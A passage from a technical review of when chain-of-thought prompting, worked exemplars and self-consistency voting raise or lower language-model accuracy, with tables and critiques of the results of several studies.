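| Heap, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Heap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Trie, GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
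| Trie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

For GPT-4.1, one added sentence beat the crafted prompts. On the heap task, it also beat two more elaborate methods, one that asks for a plan first (0.88) and one that breaks the problem into parts chosen by hand (0.91). However, the baseline prompt in the first column included the instruction "No additional text needed", which discourages the model from reasoning in writing. The rise from 0.58 to 0.96 therefore reflects a change from discouraging reasoning to inviting it, and a prompt that did neither might have scored somewhere in between.

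The result doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best heap score without reasoning and lost 9 points when asked for it, as expected from the break-even calculation. Its score on tries fell too far for that to be the explanation. He and colleagues accept only an exact match, so a consistent difference in how the model wrote out the tree could produce a score near zero, but they don't say what went wrong.

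Showing GPT-4.1 a worked solution was less useful than telling it to think. A worked solution also prescribes how to reason, and the prescribed way can be worse than the model's own. He and colleagues saw this with hash maps, which store values for lookup by key. Exemplars with reasoning in a structured data format lowered accuracy, and accuracy recovered when they rewrote the same reasoning as ordinary prose. Exemplars were more useful for uncommon data structures. On suffix trees, which index every ending of a word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.24 when told to think and 0.56 when shown a worked solution.

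### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

The serial-computation argument explains where CoT helps, but it is less informative about where CoT does real damage. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such cases in psychology. They took six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, adapted them for models and compared CoT with direct answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did all six:

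| Task | GPT-4o, direct → CoT | Claude 3 Opus, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Learning labels with exceptions (rounds needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (one of three datasets) | 53.2% → 93.9% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
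| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing the best apartment (when it is clearly best) | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% |

In the grammar task, a model was given 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string did too. The wrong strings differed from correct ones by a single letter. CoT lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, although three of the Llama models lost only about 2 points and scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The eighth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 65.9% without CoT to 67.7% with it.

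The largest loss Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. GPT-4o scored only 87.5% on all 4,400 problems, so the subset seems to have suited direct answering unusually well. Reasoning still probably accounts for most of the gap, because GPT-4o itself scored only 62.5% with ordinary CoT and 64.6% with tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning.

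The face task had 500 generated problems in which the model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the candidates fitted the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on, so a verbal description could not tell them apart. All six models did worse with CoT. Even without CoT, two of them scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person. The evidence therefore rests on the other four, which lost between 3 and 14 points. The loss also appeared when the model only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person, so it is unlikely that the reasoning merely made the models confuse the order of the pictures.

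The third task shows most clearly how CoT does harm. A model went through a list of ten vehicles for up to 15 rounds, guessing each vehicle's label and then being told the right one. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Without CoT, GPT-4o matched plates to labels and usually had a perfect round by the second or third attempt. With CoT, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score from following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions, even though the right answers were in its prompt. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the model to match licence plates, CoT did as well as direct answering, so the model could reason its way to the right answers but reasoned towards the general rule without that instruction.

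#### Where models did not follow people

The remaining tasks gave mixed results. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. But CoT raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which had been close to chance, by about 26 to 43 points on the two larger datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had scored higher without CoT, lost 4 to 8 points on those datasets.

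In the cup task, people do better if they imagine the tilting movement than if they reason about it in words. Models have no experience of movement, so Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning had no better method to displace. They found no significant differences, but they had only 100 problems, and accuracy ranged from 31% to 42%. Even InternVL2 76B's drop from 39% to 31% was not significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

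In the original apartment study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. A model can reread any of the statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from CoT. Llama 3.1 70B fell from over 40% to 20% or less with CoT, but mostly because it failed to give an answer after its chain of thought. The best apartment was defined as the one with the highest average rating across 80 features, so the models' task was to estimate and add up numbers, which is the sort of task where Sprague and colleagues would expect CoT to help.

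#### How far the analogy goes

Three out of six is not obviously better than chance, so Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures predict model failures. They took 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues and drew 100,000 random samples of 50, the number of results in their own study. No sample had a larger average loss from CoT than their own results, and only 11 had as many losses.

This shows that their set of tasks was unusually bad for CoT, but it overstates the certainty because the 50 results are not independent. They come from just six tasks, with several models on each, and models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. It would be more convincing to pick new tasks from the psychological literature, record a prediction for each and then run the models.

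The analogy with people also risks fitting any result. If reasoning hurts models on the same tasks where it hurts people, the analogy succeeds, and if it doesn't, the mismatch can be attributed to some difference between models and people. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving reasons for treating the last three tasks differently before presenting their results. They also concede that their adaptations of the tasks may have removed the effect, and they do not claim that models think as people do. The human evidence itself is mixed, since only some studies find that looking for verbal rules impairs grammar learning.

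A simpler reading is possible without assuming that models and people share a psychology. CoT helped when the answer could be worked out step by step from written premises, as with logic and adding up ratings. It hurt when the useful information was hard to put into words, as with faces and hidden grammars, or when putting the reasoning into words favoured a rule over its exceptions. On this reading, psychology is a good place to look for tasks where CoT might hurt, but the features of those tasks explain why it does.

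### Finding a rule from examples

The grammar task required a model to pick up a pattern from examples. Zheng and colleagues studied such tasks on a much larger scale, testing 16 models on nine benchmarks in which a definite rule links each input to its output. Some use grids of coloured cells, others lists of numbers or translations into an invented language. The model is given a few input-output pairs and has to produce the output for a new input. These pairs were the same with and without CoT and contained no reasoning.

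Direct answering beat CoT by an average of 5.1 points, a large gap on tests this hard, where the reported figures imply average scores of about 30% for direct answering and 25% for CoT. More elaborate methods did worse than CoT. Tree-of-thought prompting trailed direct answering by 9.6 points, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, trailed it by 8.0. Larger models such as GPT-4o sometimes did about as well with reasoning as without it, but reasoning rarely beat direct answering.

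The losses were greatest on the symbolic benchmarks. This seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues, who found that symbolic tasks gain the most, but the tasks differ in what the model has to do. In a typical arithmetic problem, the model applies known rules. In a grid puzzle, it has to discover the rule first, and writing out steps does not help much if they follow the wrong rule.

Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation on two benchmarks by separating the stages. They asked six models to state the rule behind the examples, and separately gave them the correct rule to apply. The models were consistently worse at finding rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, an invented-language task, they succeeded at both stages on 5.3% of items, but answered 16.7% correctly with CoT. So at least two-thirds of the correct CoT answers were on items where the model had failed one or both stages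 when tested separately.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model writing out its reasoning still uses the examples implicitly, as it does when answering directly, and that this often lets it answer correctly despite a bad rule. Their results are consistent with this. Among the cases where CoT succeeded, those where direct answering was right and the stated rule wrong were 3.6 times as common as the reverse on MiniSCAN, and 7.5 times as common on a benchmark of number lists. However, they tested direct answering and rule-stating in separate runs, so the figures do not show what produced any particular answer.

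The other part of their explanation is the distance that written reasoning puts between the exemplars and the answer. To test the effect of length apart from content, they had models write irrelevant text before answering, either one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew from about 150 to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy improved substantially when they kept the reasoning but moved it in front of the exemplars, so that nothing separated the exemplars from the answer.

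The content of the reasoning must have lowered accuracy too, because distance cannot explain the whole loss. Moving the reasoning to the front still left accuracy below that of direct answering. On two benchmarks, reciting sonnets or counting down did less harm than actual reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of exemplars from 3 to 15 on the two benchmarks where they could vary it, CoT fell further behind direct answering. Direct answering may gain more from each added exemplar, but two benchmarks are too few to support a general rule. Still, the result means that the effects of exemplars and reasoning don't simply add up, so a tester can't choose the best setting for each separately.

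### Small models and the length of reasoning

Most of the models discussed so far have been fairly large. Smaller models should make more mistakes per step, so CoT should be more likely to lower their accuracy. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared models of different sizes from Google's Gemma family on 7,663 multiple-choice medical questions. CoT lowered the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3's accuracy from 34.6% to 27.7% and the four-billion version's from 44.1% to 40.2%, but raised the 27-billion version's from 55.3% to 58.4%. The margin of error was about 1.2 points, so all three changes are probably real.

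Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that models need roughly eight billion parameters to reason well enough to benefit, but they tested none between four and 27 billion. Another of their experiments suggests that size may not be the explanation. They made models reason for longer by repeatedly asking them to continue reflecting until they had written a minimum amount. With at least 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the smallest model scored 46.2%, well above its score without any reasoning. If it were simply too small to reason, more reasoning should have lowered its score.

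Model size did not reliably predict the effect of CoT on their other questions either. They used 1,000 questions about medical research, each answerable from the summary of a particular paper. Without the summary, CoT lowered the score of every model, including the largest. Some of these scores were below 25%, which is worse than guessing on questions with two to four options, so the drop may partly reflect trouble with the format. With the summary in the prompt, CoT raised the score of the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 from 60.3% to 64.7%, but lowered that of a version with extra medical training from 73.1% to 56.2%.

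The forced-reasoning experiment also shows accuracy peaking at a middle length, as in the toy model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had the summary:

| Model | Direct | CoT | At least 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 60.3 | 64.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 60.0 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 68.9 | 61.3 |

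The margin of error is about 2.9 points, so the exact location of each peak is uncertain, but the rise and later fall are clear. When the models had no summary and had to rely on their training, accuracy mostly kept rising. On the larger set of questions, the 27-billion-parameter model with medical training went from 58.1% at 128 tokens to 80.1% at 1,024.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the difference to how much work the task leaves for the model. If the answer is in the summary, a model needs only a few sentences to find it, and further reflection gives it chances to switch to another answer. The four-billion-parameter model with medical training abandoned 13.2% of its initially correct answers this way. But to get more text, they had to keep telling the model to reflect again, which may have implied that its answer was wrong. A long answer written in one go might not show the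 same decline.

### Retrieving facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that reasoning can help considerably with questions about single facts. These questions are the hardest case for the serial-computation argument. Naming the band that played its first concert at a particular club, for example, involves no calculation, so written steps seem unnecessary.

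One study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there). The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but roughly a quarter to a third of the facts did not count as known when the models answered directly.

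When Calderon and colleagues turned on built-in reasoning in models trained for it, the models recovered 40% to 65% of these stored but inaccessible facts. They recovered no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped them recall stored facts. Reasoning helped most where direct answering was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from little-read pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. A fact counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so the model must already have been able to produce some of the recovered facts in answer to some questions but not others.

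*Thinking to Recall* proposes two ways reasoning may help. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. The second mechanism resembles the way exemplars work, except that the model supplies the helpful context itself. Another possible explanation is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues reject this for models trained to reason, because those models' repeated answers became more consistently correct.

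These results don't show that a CoT prompt would do the same for a model that wasn't trained to reason. Calderon and colleagues used CoT prompts for Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, but the 40% to 65% applies only to the models trained to reason. Even for those models, adding an instruction is different from switching the reasoning on. Ma and Hewitt gained less than one point from "think step by step".

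## Voting over several answers: when self-consistency helps and when it backfires

### What the vote returns

With sampling on, a model may reason differently each time it gets the same question, so one chain of thought may avoid a mistake that spoils another. Self-consistency depends on mistakes leading to many different wrong answers while sound reasoning repeatedly leads to the same right one.

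Wang and colleagues define the winner among m sampled answers, a1 to am, as

```
the answer a that maximises  1(a1 = a) + 1(a2 = a) + ... + 1(am = a)
```

where 1(...) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. As m grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the model:

```
P(answer | question) = sum over chains of reasoning of
                       P(chain, answer | question)
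```

Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the vote in effect adds up their probabilities. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, which may end in an answer that few other chains reach. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, did not subtract the last 15 miles and put the stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer of 25 miles through different reasoning.

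Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved that with enough samples the vote returns the model's most likely answer. So a large vote helps on a question only if that answer is right. If that answer is wrong, a single sample may still be right, but a large vote almost never will be. On one fact-checking question in their study, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict in 34% of samples and a particular wrong verdict in 56%, so a large enough vote would almost always return the wrong one.

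The right answer can win the vote without a majority. If the model gives it 30% of the time and the other 70% is spread thinly over dozens of wrong numbers, the vote still converges on it. Mistakes in arithmetic can scatter like this because the answer could be any number. On a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option, mistakes are more likely to cluster on that option. Voting can therefore raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another, even when the two have the same single-sample accuracy.

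### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. Each sample has a 0.85 chance of being right on an easy question and a 0.45 chance on a hard one, independently of the other samples. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote:

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
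| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 32.1% | 66.0% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |

Almost all of the gain on the easy questions comes from the first few samples. On the hard questions, the right and wrong answers are nearly tied, so it takes many samples for the wrong one to win the vote reliably. Accuracy on the whole test therefore rises at first, then falls towards 50% as more samples are added.

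The proof by Chen and colleagues contains a formula for the effect of two more samples. Going from K samples (an odd number) to K + 2 changes accuracy on this test by

```
C(K, M) × [ 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.85 × 0.15)^M
          − 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.55 × 0.45)^M ],    M = (K + 1)/2
```

where C(K, M) is the number of ways to choose M samples out of K, and 0.7 and 0.1 are the gaps between the two answers' probabilities on easy and hard questions. Two extra samples can change the result only if the leading answer is one vote ahead and both go against it. The first term in the brackets is larger when M is 1 or 2 and the second is larger from M = 3 onwards, so accuracy peaks at five samples. (The theorem as printed in the paper would have accuracy rise forever here, which is impossible when the limit is 50%. The formula in the proof and the paper's own simulations give the right shape.)

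Accuracy can also fall before it rises as the number of votes grows. If a sampled answer has a 0.65 chance of being correct on easy questions and a 0.1 chance on hard ones, voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions almost immediately and raises it on the easy ones slowly.

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on four real sets of multiple-choice questions. On 500 fact-checking claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000. More samples improved accuracy on the claims where the model's most likely answer was right and reduced it on the others, which follows almost from how the groups were defined. The peak is more informative because it shows that a real test contained both kinds of question in the proportions needed to produce one.

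### The early results and the repair of CoT

Voting lowered none of the scores that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 for four language models on 12 arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tests. They took 40 samples per question and compared the most common answer with a single greedy CoT answer. Voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

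Even very weak models could benefit from voting. It raised the GSM8K score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 4.1% to 7.3%, which was possible only because the model's wrong answers were scattered. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with either one answer or 40.

Wang and colleagues also looked at tasks where CoT can do worse than direct answering. In e-SNLI and RTE, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. ANLI is a harder version of the same task, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about facts. These are the scores for PaLM-540B:

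| Task | Direct answer | CoT | CoT with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, first round | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

The strongest evidence that voting can repair the harm done by CoT comes from e-SNLI, where voting recovered the 4.8 points that CoT had lost and added another 2.6. CoT must have introduced many errors there while leaving the correct answer the most likely one on most of the affected questions.

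Wang and colleagues compare a vote over 40 reasoned answers with a single direct answer. They report no vote over direct answers on these tasks, so we don't know whether reasoning would help if the direct answers were also sampled 40 times and put to a vote. The 81% in the tumour study may also include a loss from CoT that voting made up for.

Voting also can't repair reasoning that goes wrong the same way each time. When GPT-4o had to learn vehicle labels that included exceptions to a general rule, CoT kept leading it to apply the rule. If most samples apply the rule to an exception, the majority answer will be wrong.

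### Voting on questions of fact

Asking for reasoning adds little on many factual questions, so one might expect voting to add little too. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, tested this by dividing the 57 subjects of MMLU into symbolic reasoning and fact retrieval, based mainly on whether their questions contain equals signs. GPT-4o scored as follows:

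| Subjects | Direct answer | CoT | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 75.45% | 90.38% | 91.32% | 91.94% |
| Fact retrieval | 85.56% | 87.12% | 87.85% | 88.04% |

Voting produced small but statistically significant gains over CoT on both. On the factual subjects, the gain was 0.73 points for five times the computation. Hoshino and colleagues found that the model could produce different plausible justifications for the same factual question, some leading to the wrong option, and voting can correct some of these errors.

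In a second case from the same study, voting also made up for the loss from CoT. On the factual subjects, CoT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 80.65% to 79.29%. A vote over five samples raised it only to 79.81%, but a vote over 20 raised it to 81.65%.

The division into subjects is crude, because the factual group includes high-school statistics and a set of moral scenarios. CoT had raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these by 12.5 and 14.3 points, so not everything in the group is fact retrieval. A medical exam with almost no symbolic questions is a cleaner test. GPT-4o's accuracy on it rose from 76.76% with CoT to 77.67% with five samples and 77.41% with 20. The benefit for factual questions is probably real, but only about one point.

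On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, voting added 17.9 points for PaLM-540B but only 0.23 for GPT-4o, which rose from 84.23% to 84.46%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on this test, which suggests that some of GPT-4o's remaining errors came from the parser misreading its answers. Voting cannot fix an error if the parser misreads every sample in the same way.

### Hard science questions

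Voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted such questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 112 questions (56.6%) for Qwen and on 130 (65.7%) for Llama. Average accuracy still rose with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

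Both can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. Voting lowers accuracy on a question by 20 points if the right answer appears in 20% of samples and loses, but raises it by 60 points if the right answer appears in 40% and wins. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66 points.

The 56.6% share of questions that lose largely reflects that the test was too hard for Qwen. Its vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and nearly all of those count as losses because a single sample usually had at least a small chance of being right. Voting is still the better choice for getting as many right answers as possible, although the case for it is weak. Bahuguna formed the predictions on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151, where Qwen averaged 31.8% with or without voting. Llama scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weaker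 evidence.

If a tester knew on which questions voting would lower accuracy, they could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimates that choosing perfectly would raise Qwen's accuracy by about 10 to 12 points over single samples. Even then, on a question where the most likely answer is wrong, using a single sample would only replace a near-certain error with a modest chance of being right.

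#### Why agreement did not identify them

The obvious way to find these questions is to check how many samples agree. Bahuguna tried a rule that drew eight samples, returned the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. Qwen scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always voted over 64.

The rule was unlikely to produce a large improvement, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually pick the same answer. It saved money by using about 40 samples per question instead of 64, but it could not avoid a mistake that most samples shared.

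A separate problem is that high agreement was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The table groups the 198 questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer:

| Share in agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: vote correct | Llama: questions | Llama: vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

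When more than 75% of Qwen's answers agreed, the majority answer was more likely to be right, but it was still wrong almost half the time. Llama was slightly less accurate at high agreement than at low. Its high-agreement group had only 35 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points, so there is no sign that agreement helped, but the result doesn't show that it was misleading. Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation for the weak link between agreement and correctness and offers no new one.

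#### Why entropy did not identify them

Bahuguna also tried entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy should mean that the model is confident. But the rule averaged entropy over the whole output, which had about 602 tokens, and only one of them was the answer. In a sample of outputs, the average was 0.2232 nats with the answer token and 0.2237 nats without it. The average therefore measured how predictable the prose was and had almost nothing to do with the answer.

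For Qwen, the only model this part of the study covers, looking only at the answer token did not solve the problem. When a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave the sample's answer at least 780 million times the probability of the next most likely option. This is probably because the reasoning had settled the answer before the model wrote the letter. Across the whole test, the ratio was very large somewhat more often for correct samples than for incorrect ones (82% against 76%). Among samples for the same question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference, so the ratio couldn't be used to choose between conflicting answers.

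### What agreement is good for

Agreement among sampled answers predicts correctness better on easier tests. Wang and colleagues found that it closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K. In Hoshino and colleagues' 20-sample votes, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.46 on symbolic subjects and 0.42 on factual ones.

These results are compatible with those on GPQA. Agreement measures how far the model favours its most likely answer, so on a test where that answer is usually right, answers with high agreement are usually right. But the model's errors can still be very consistent. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the team behind *How to Ask the AI*) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. For 60% of their errors, the consistency score across reworded versions of the question was at least 0.8.

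Even when agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, acting on it may not improve the score. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, writes the effect of replacing some answers as

```
change in accuracy = P(replaced, wrong before, right after)
                   − P(replaced, right before, wrong after)
```

Even if disagreement between samples identifies every wrong answer, voting doesn't improve accuracy when the replacements are also wrong. Something close to this happened when Sethi had a three-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 30 tasks in a simulated house. Agreement between samples ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 91% of the time, but voting succeeded on exactly the same 11 tasks as greedy decoding and used 2.5 times as many calls.

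Agreement among samples can be useful even when voting doesn't correct the answers. On 50 GSM8K problems, Sethi kept only the 30 answers with the most agreement among four samples, and about 99% of them were right. A tester can therefore have the model decline questions on which its samples disagree.

### Does voting still help the strongest models?

In January 2026, Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reported that voting made Claude Opus 4.5 worse at school arithmetic while two other models improved. The test used 100 problems from GSM8K:

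| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Claude's drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Between one sample and 20, 18 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, and a fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least that unevenly more than half the time (p = 0.58). The only significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five samples (p = 0.031), which is weak evidence because it was one of eight comparisons. Sethi calculates that reliably detecting a five-point improvement requires about 157 problems, even if every changed answer goes from wrong to right.

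Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains of reasoning, but each sample is a separate request, and the prompt doesn't include the number of samples. Mehta also measured how often the answer after reasoning differed from the answer without it, averaged over all the samples. This average shouldn't depend on the number of samples, yet for Claude it was 27% with one sample, 89% with five and 66% with 20. Something else must have changed between the runs, which points to a fault in the experiment.

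The scores are suspicious too, so these results are not good evidence that voting harms Claude. Wang and colleagues reached 78% on GSM8K in 2022 with a version of GPT-3 and voting, and it is hard to believe that Claude Opus 4.5 could do no better on a random sample of the same test. Mehta cut outputs off at 1,024 tokens, and when the parser found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text. Either could have made right answers count as wrong. The reported 74.3% is also not a possible score on 100 problems, although the counts of changed answers imply 74%.

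*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides better evidence from the multiple-choice entrance exam for American law schools. Eight models trained to reason at length answered every question five times. On a recent exam with 77 questions, the vote changed no results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Opus 4 got two more questions right and Kimi K2 Thinking got one more. Ku reports that the strongest models' few errors were usually the same in all five samples, so voting could not correct most of them.

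On a larger set of 1,037 older questions, voting gave GPT-5 a score of 99.0%, at most 0.4 points above the 98.6% to 98.8% it scored with single answers in other runs. The gain over its first answers in the same run was larger, up from 97.3%, but those first answers were unusually poor. Voting corrected 18 of them and made no right answers wrong. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the voted score was within about 0.1 points of a separate single-answer run. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, gaining 1.2 points over both its first answers in the same run and a separate single-answer run.

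Voting could help the two small models in the study more because their answers varied more. They gave the same answer all five times on 35% and 45% of the questions in the larger set, compared with about 92% to 95% for the strongest models. Voting added 3.9 points for a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), correcting 98 wrong answers but replacing 58 right answers with wrong ones.

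Some of that model's remaining errors occurred when the right answer was among the samples but lost the vote. Ku trained a second copy of the model to score reasoning quality and used it to choose among the five samples for each question on the 77-question exam. Accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for the vote. The difference is only six questions, and the scorer learned from only 209 examples. But on the nine questions where the scorer succeeded and the vote failed, the right answer had typically appeared in only one or two of the five samples.

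## Prompt structure and models already trained to reason

The models in Ku's law-school test were trained by their developers to write long reasoning before every answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. In the usual form of this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to right answers. The model develops its own way of working, which often includes trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

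A model trained to reason already thinks step by step, so telling it to do so is a smaller intervention than giving it a worked solution. The model reads the solution before it starts reasoning, which can lead it to use the method shown instead of one that training has favoured.

According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek found that reasoning models such as R1, which it described in 2025, are sensitive to their prompts. It warned that the usual few-shot CoT prompts might lower their scores, and left exemplars out of its own evaluations. OpenAI also advised against CoT prompts in its guide to its reasoning models at the time. One possible reason for the harm is that people wrote the solutions in standard benchmark prompts for older, weaker models, and R1 could write better ones itself. If so, better exemplars should remove the harm.

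### High-quality solutions still lowered scores

Wang, Liang and colleagues (not the team that introduced self-consistency) tested this with reasoning that R1 had written, taken from a collection of 114,000 solved problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. For each test question, they put up to three of the most similarly worded problems in the prompt, with their full solutions. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

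Exemplars lowered the score of every model on both tests, and each further exemplar tended to lower it more. On AIME, scores fell by about 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one and by 4 to 8 with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 6 points is about two problems. But the scores are averages over five runs, and all five models are unlikely to have lost points on both tests by chance.

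The drop in performance is most surprising for the two distilled models. They learned to reason by imitating R1, so the exemplars matched the style of their training data. If exemplars work like a little extra training, as one theory holds, they should have helped these models.

Some of the loss from three exemplars may be due to length alone. The exemplars retrieved for AIME averaged about 6,900 tokens each, so three took up more than 20,000 of the roughly 32,000 tokens the experiment allowed for the whole context. That left about 11,000 for the model's own reasoning, which can be too few for a hard competition problem. Exemplars for GPQA were less than half as long, and the losses there were smaller. But length is a poor explanation for the loss from a single exemplar, which still left about 25,000 tokens free.

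### Copying a step and missing a method

Wang, Liang and colleagues divide the model's work into writing the reasoning and turning it into an answer:

```
P(reasoning, answer | question, exemplars)
    = P(reasoning | question, exemplars)
    × P(answer | question, reasoning, exemplars)
```

The exemplars appear in both factors, so they can interfere with either stage. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. When an exemplar looks like the question, the model may treat the two as the same problem and copy the exemplar's steps. When the exemplar contains a useful method, the model may fail to recognise it or apply it wrongly.

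In their example of copying, the model was given an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved exemplar used the same digits but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The model reused this split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

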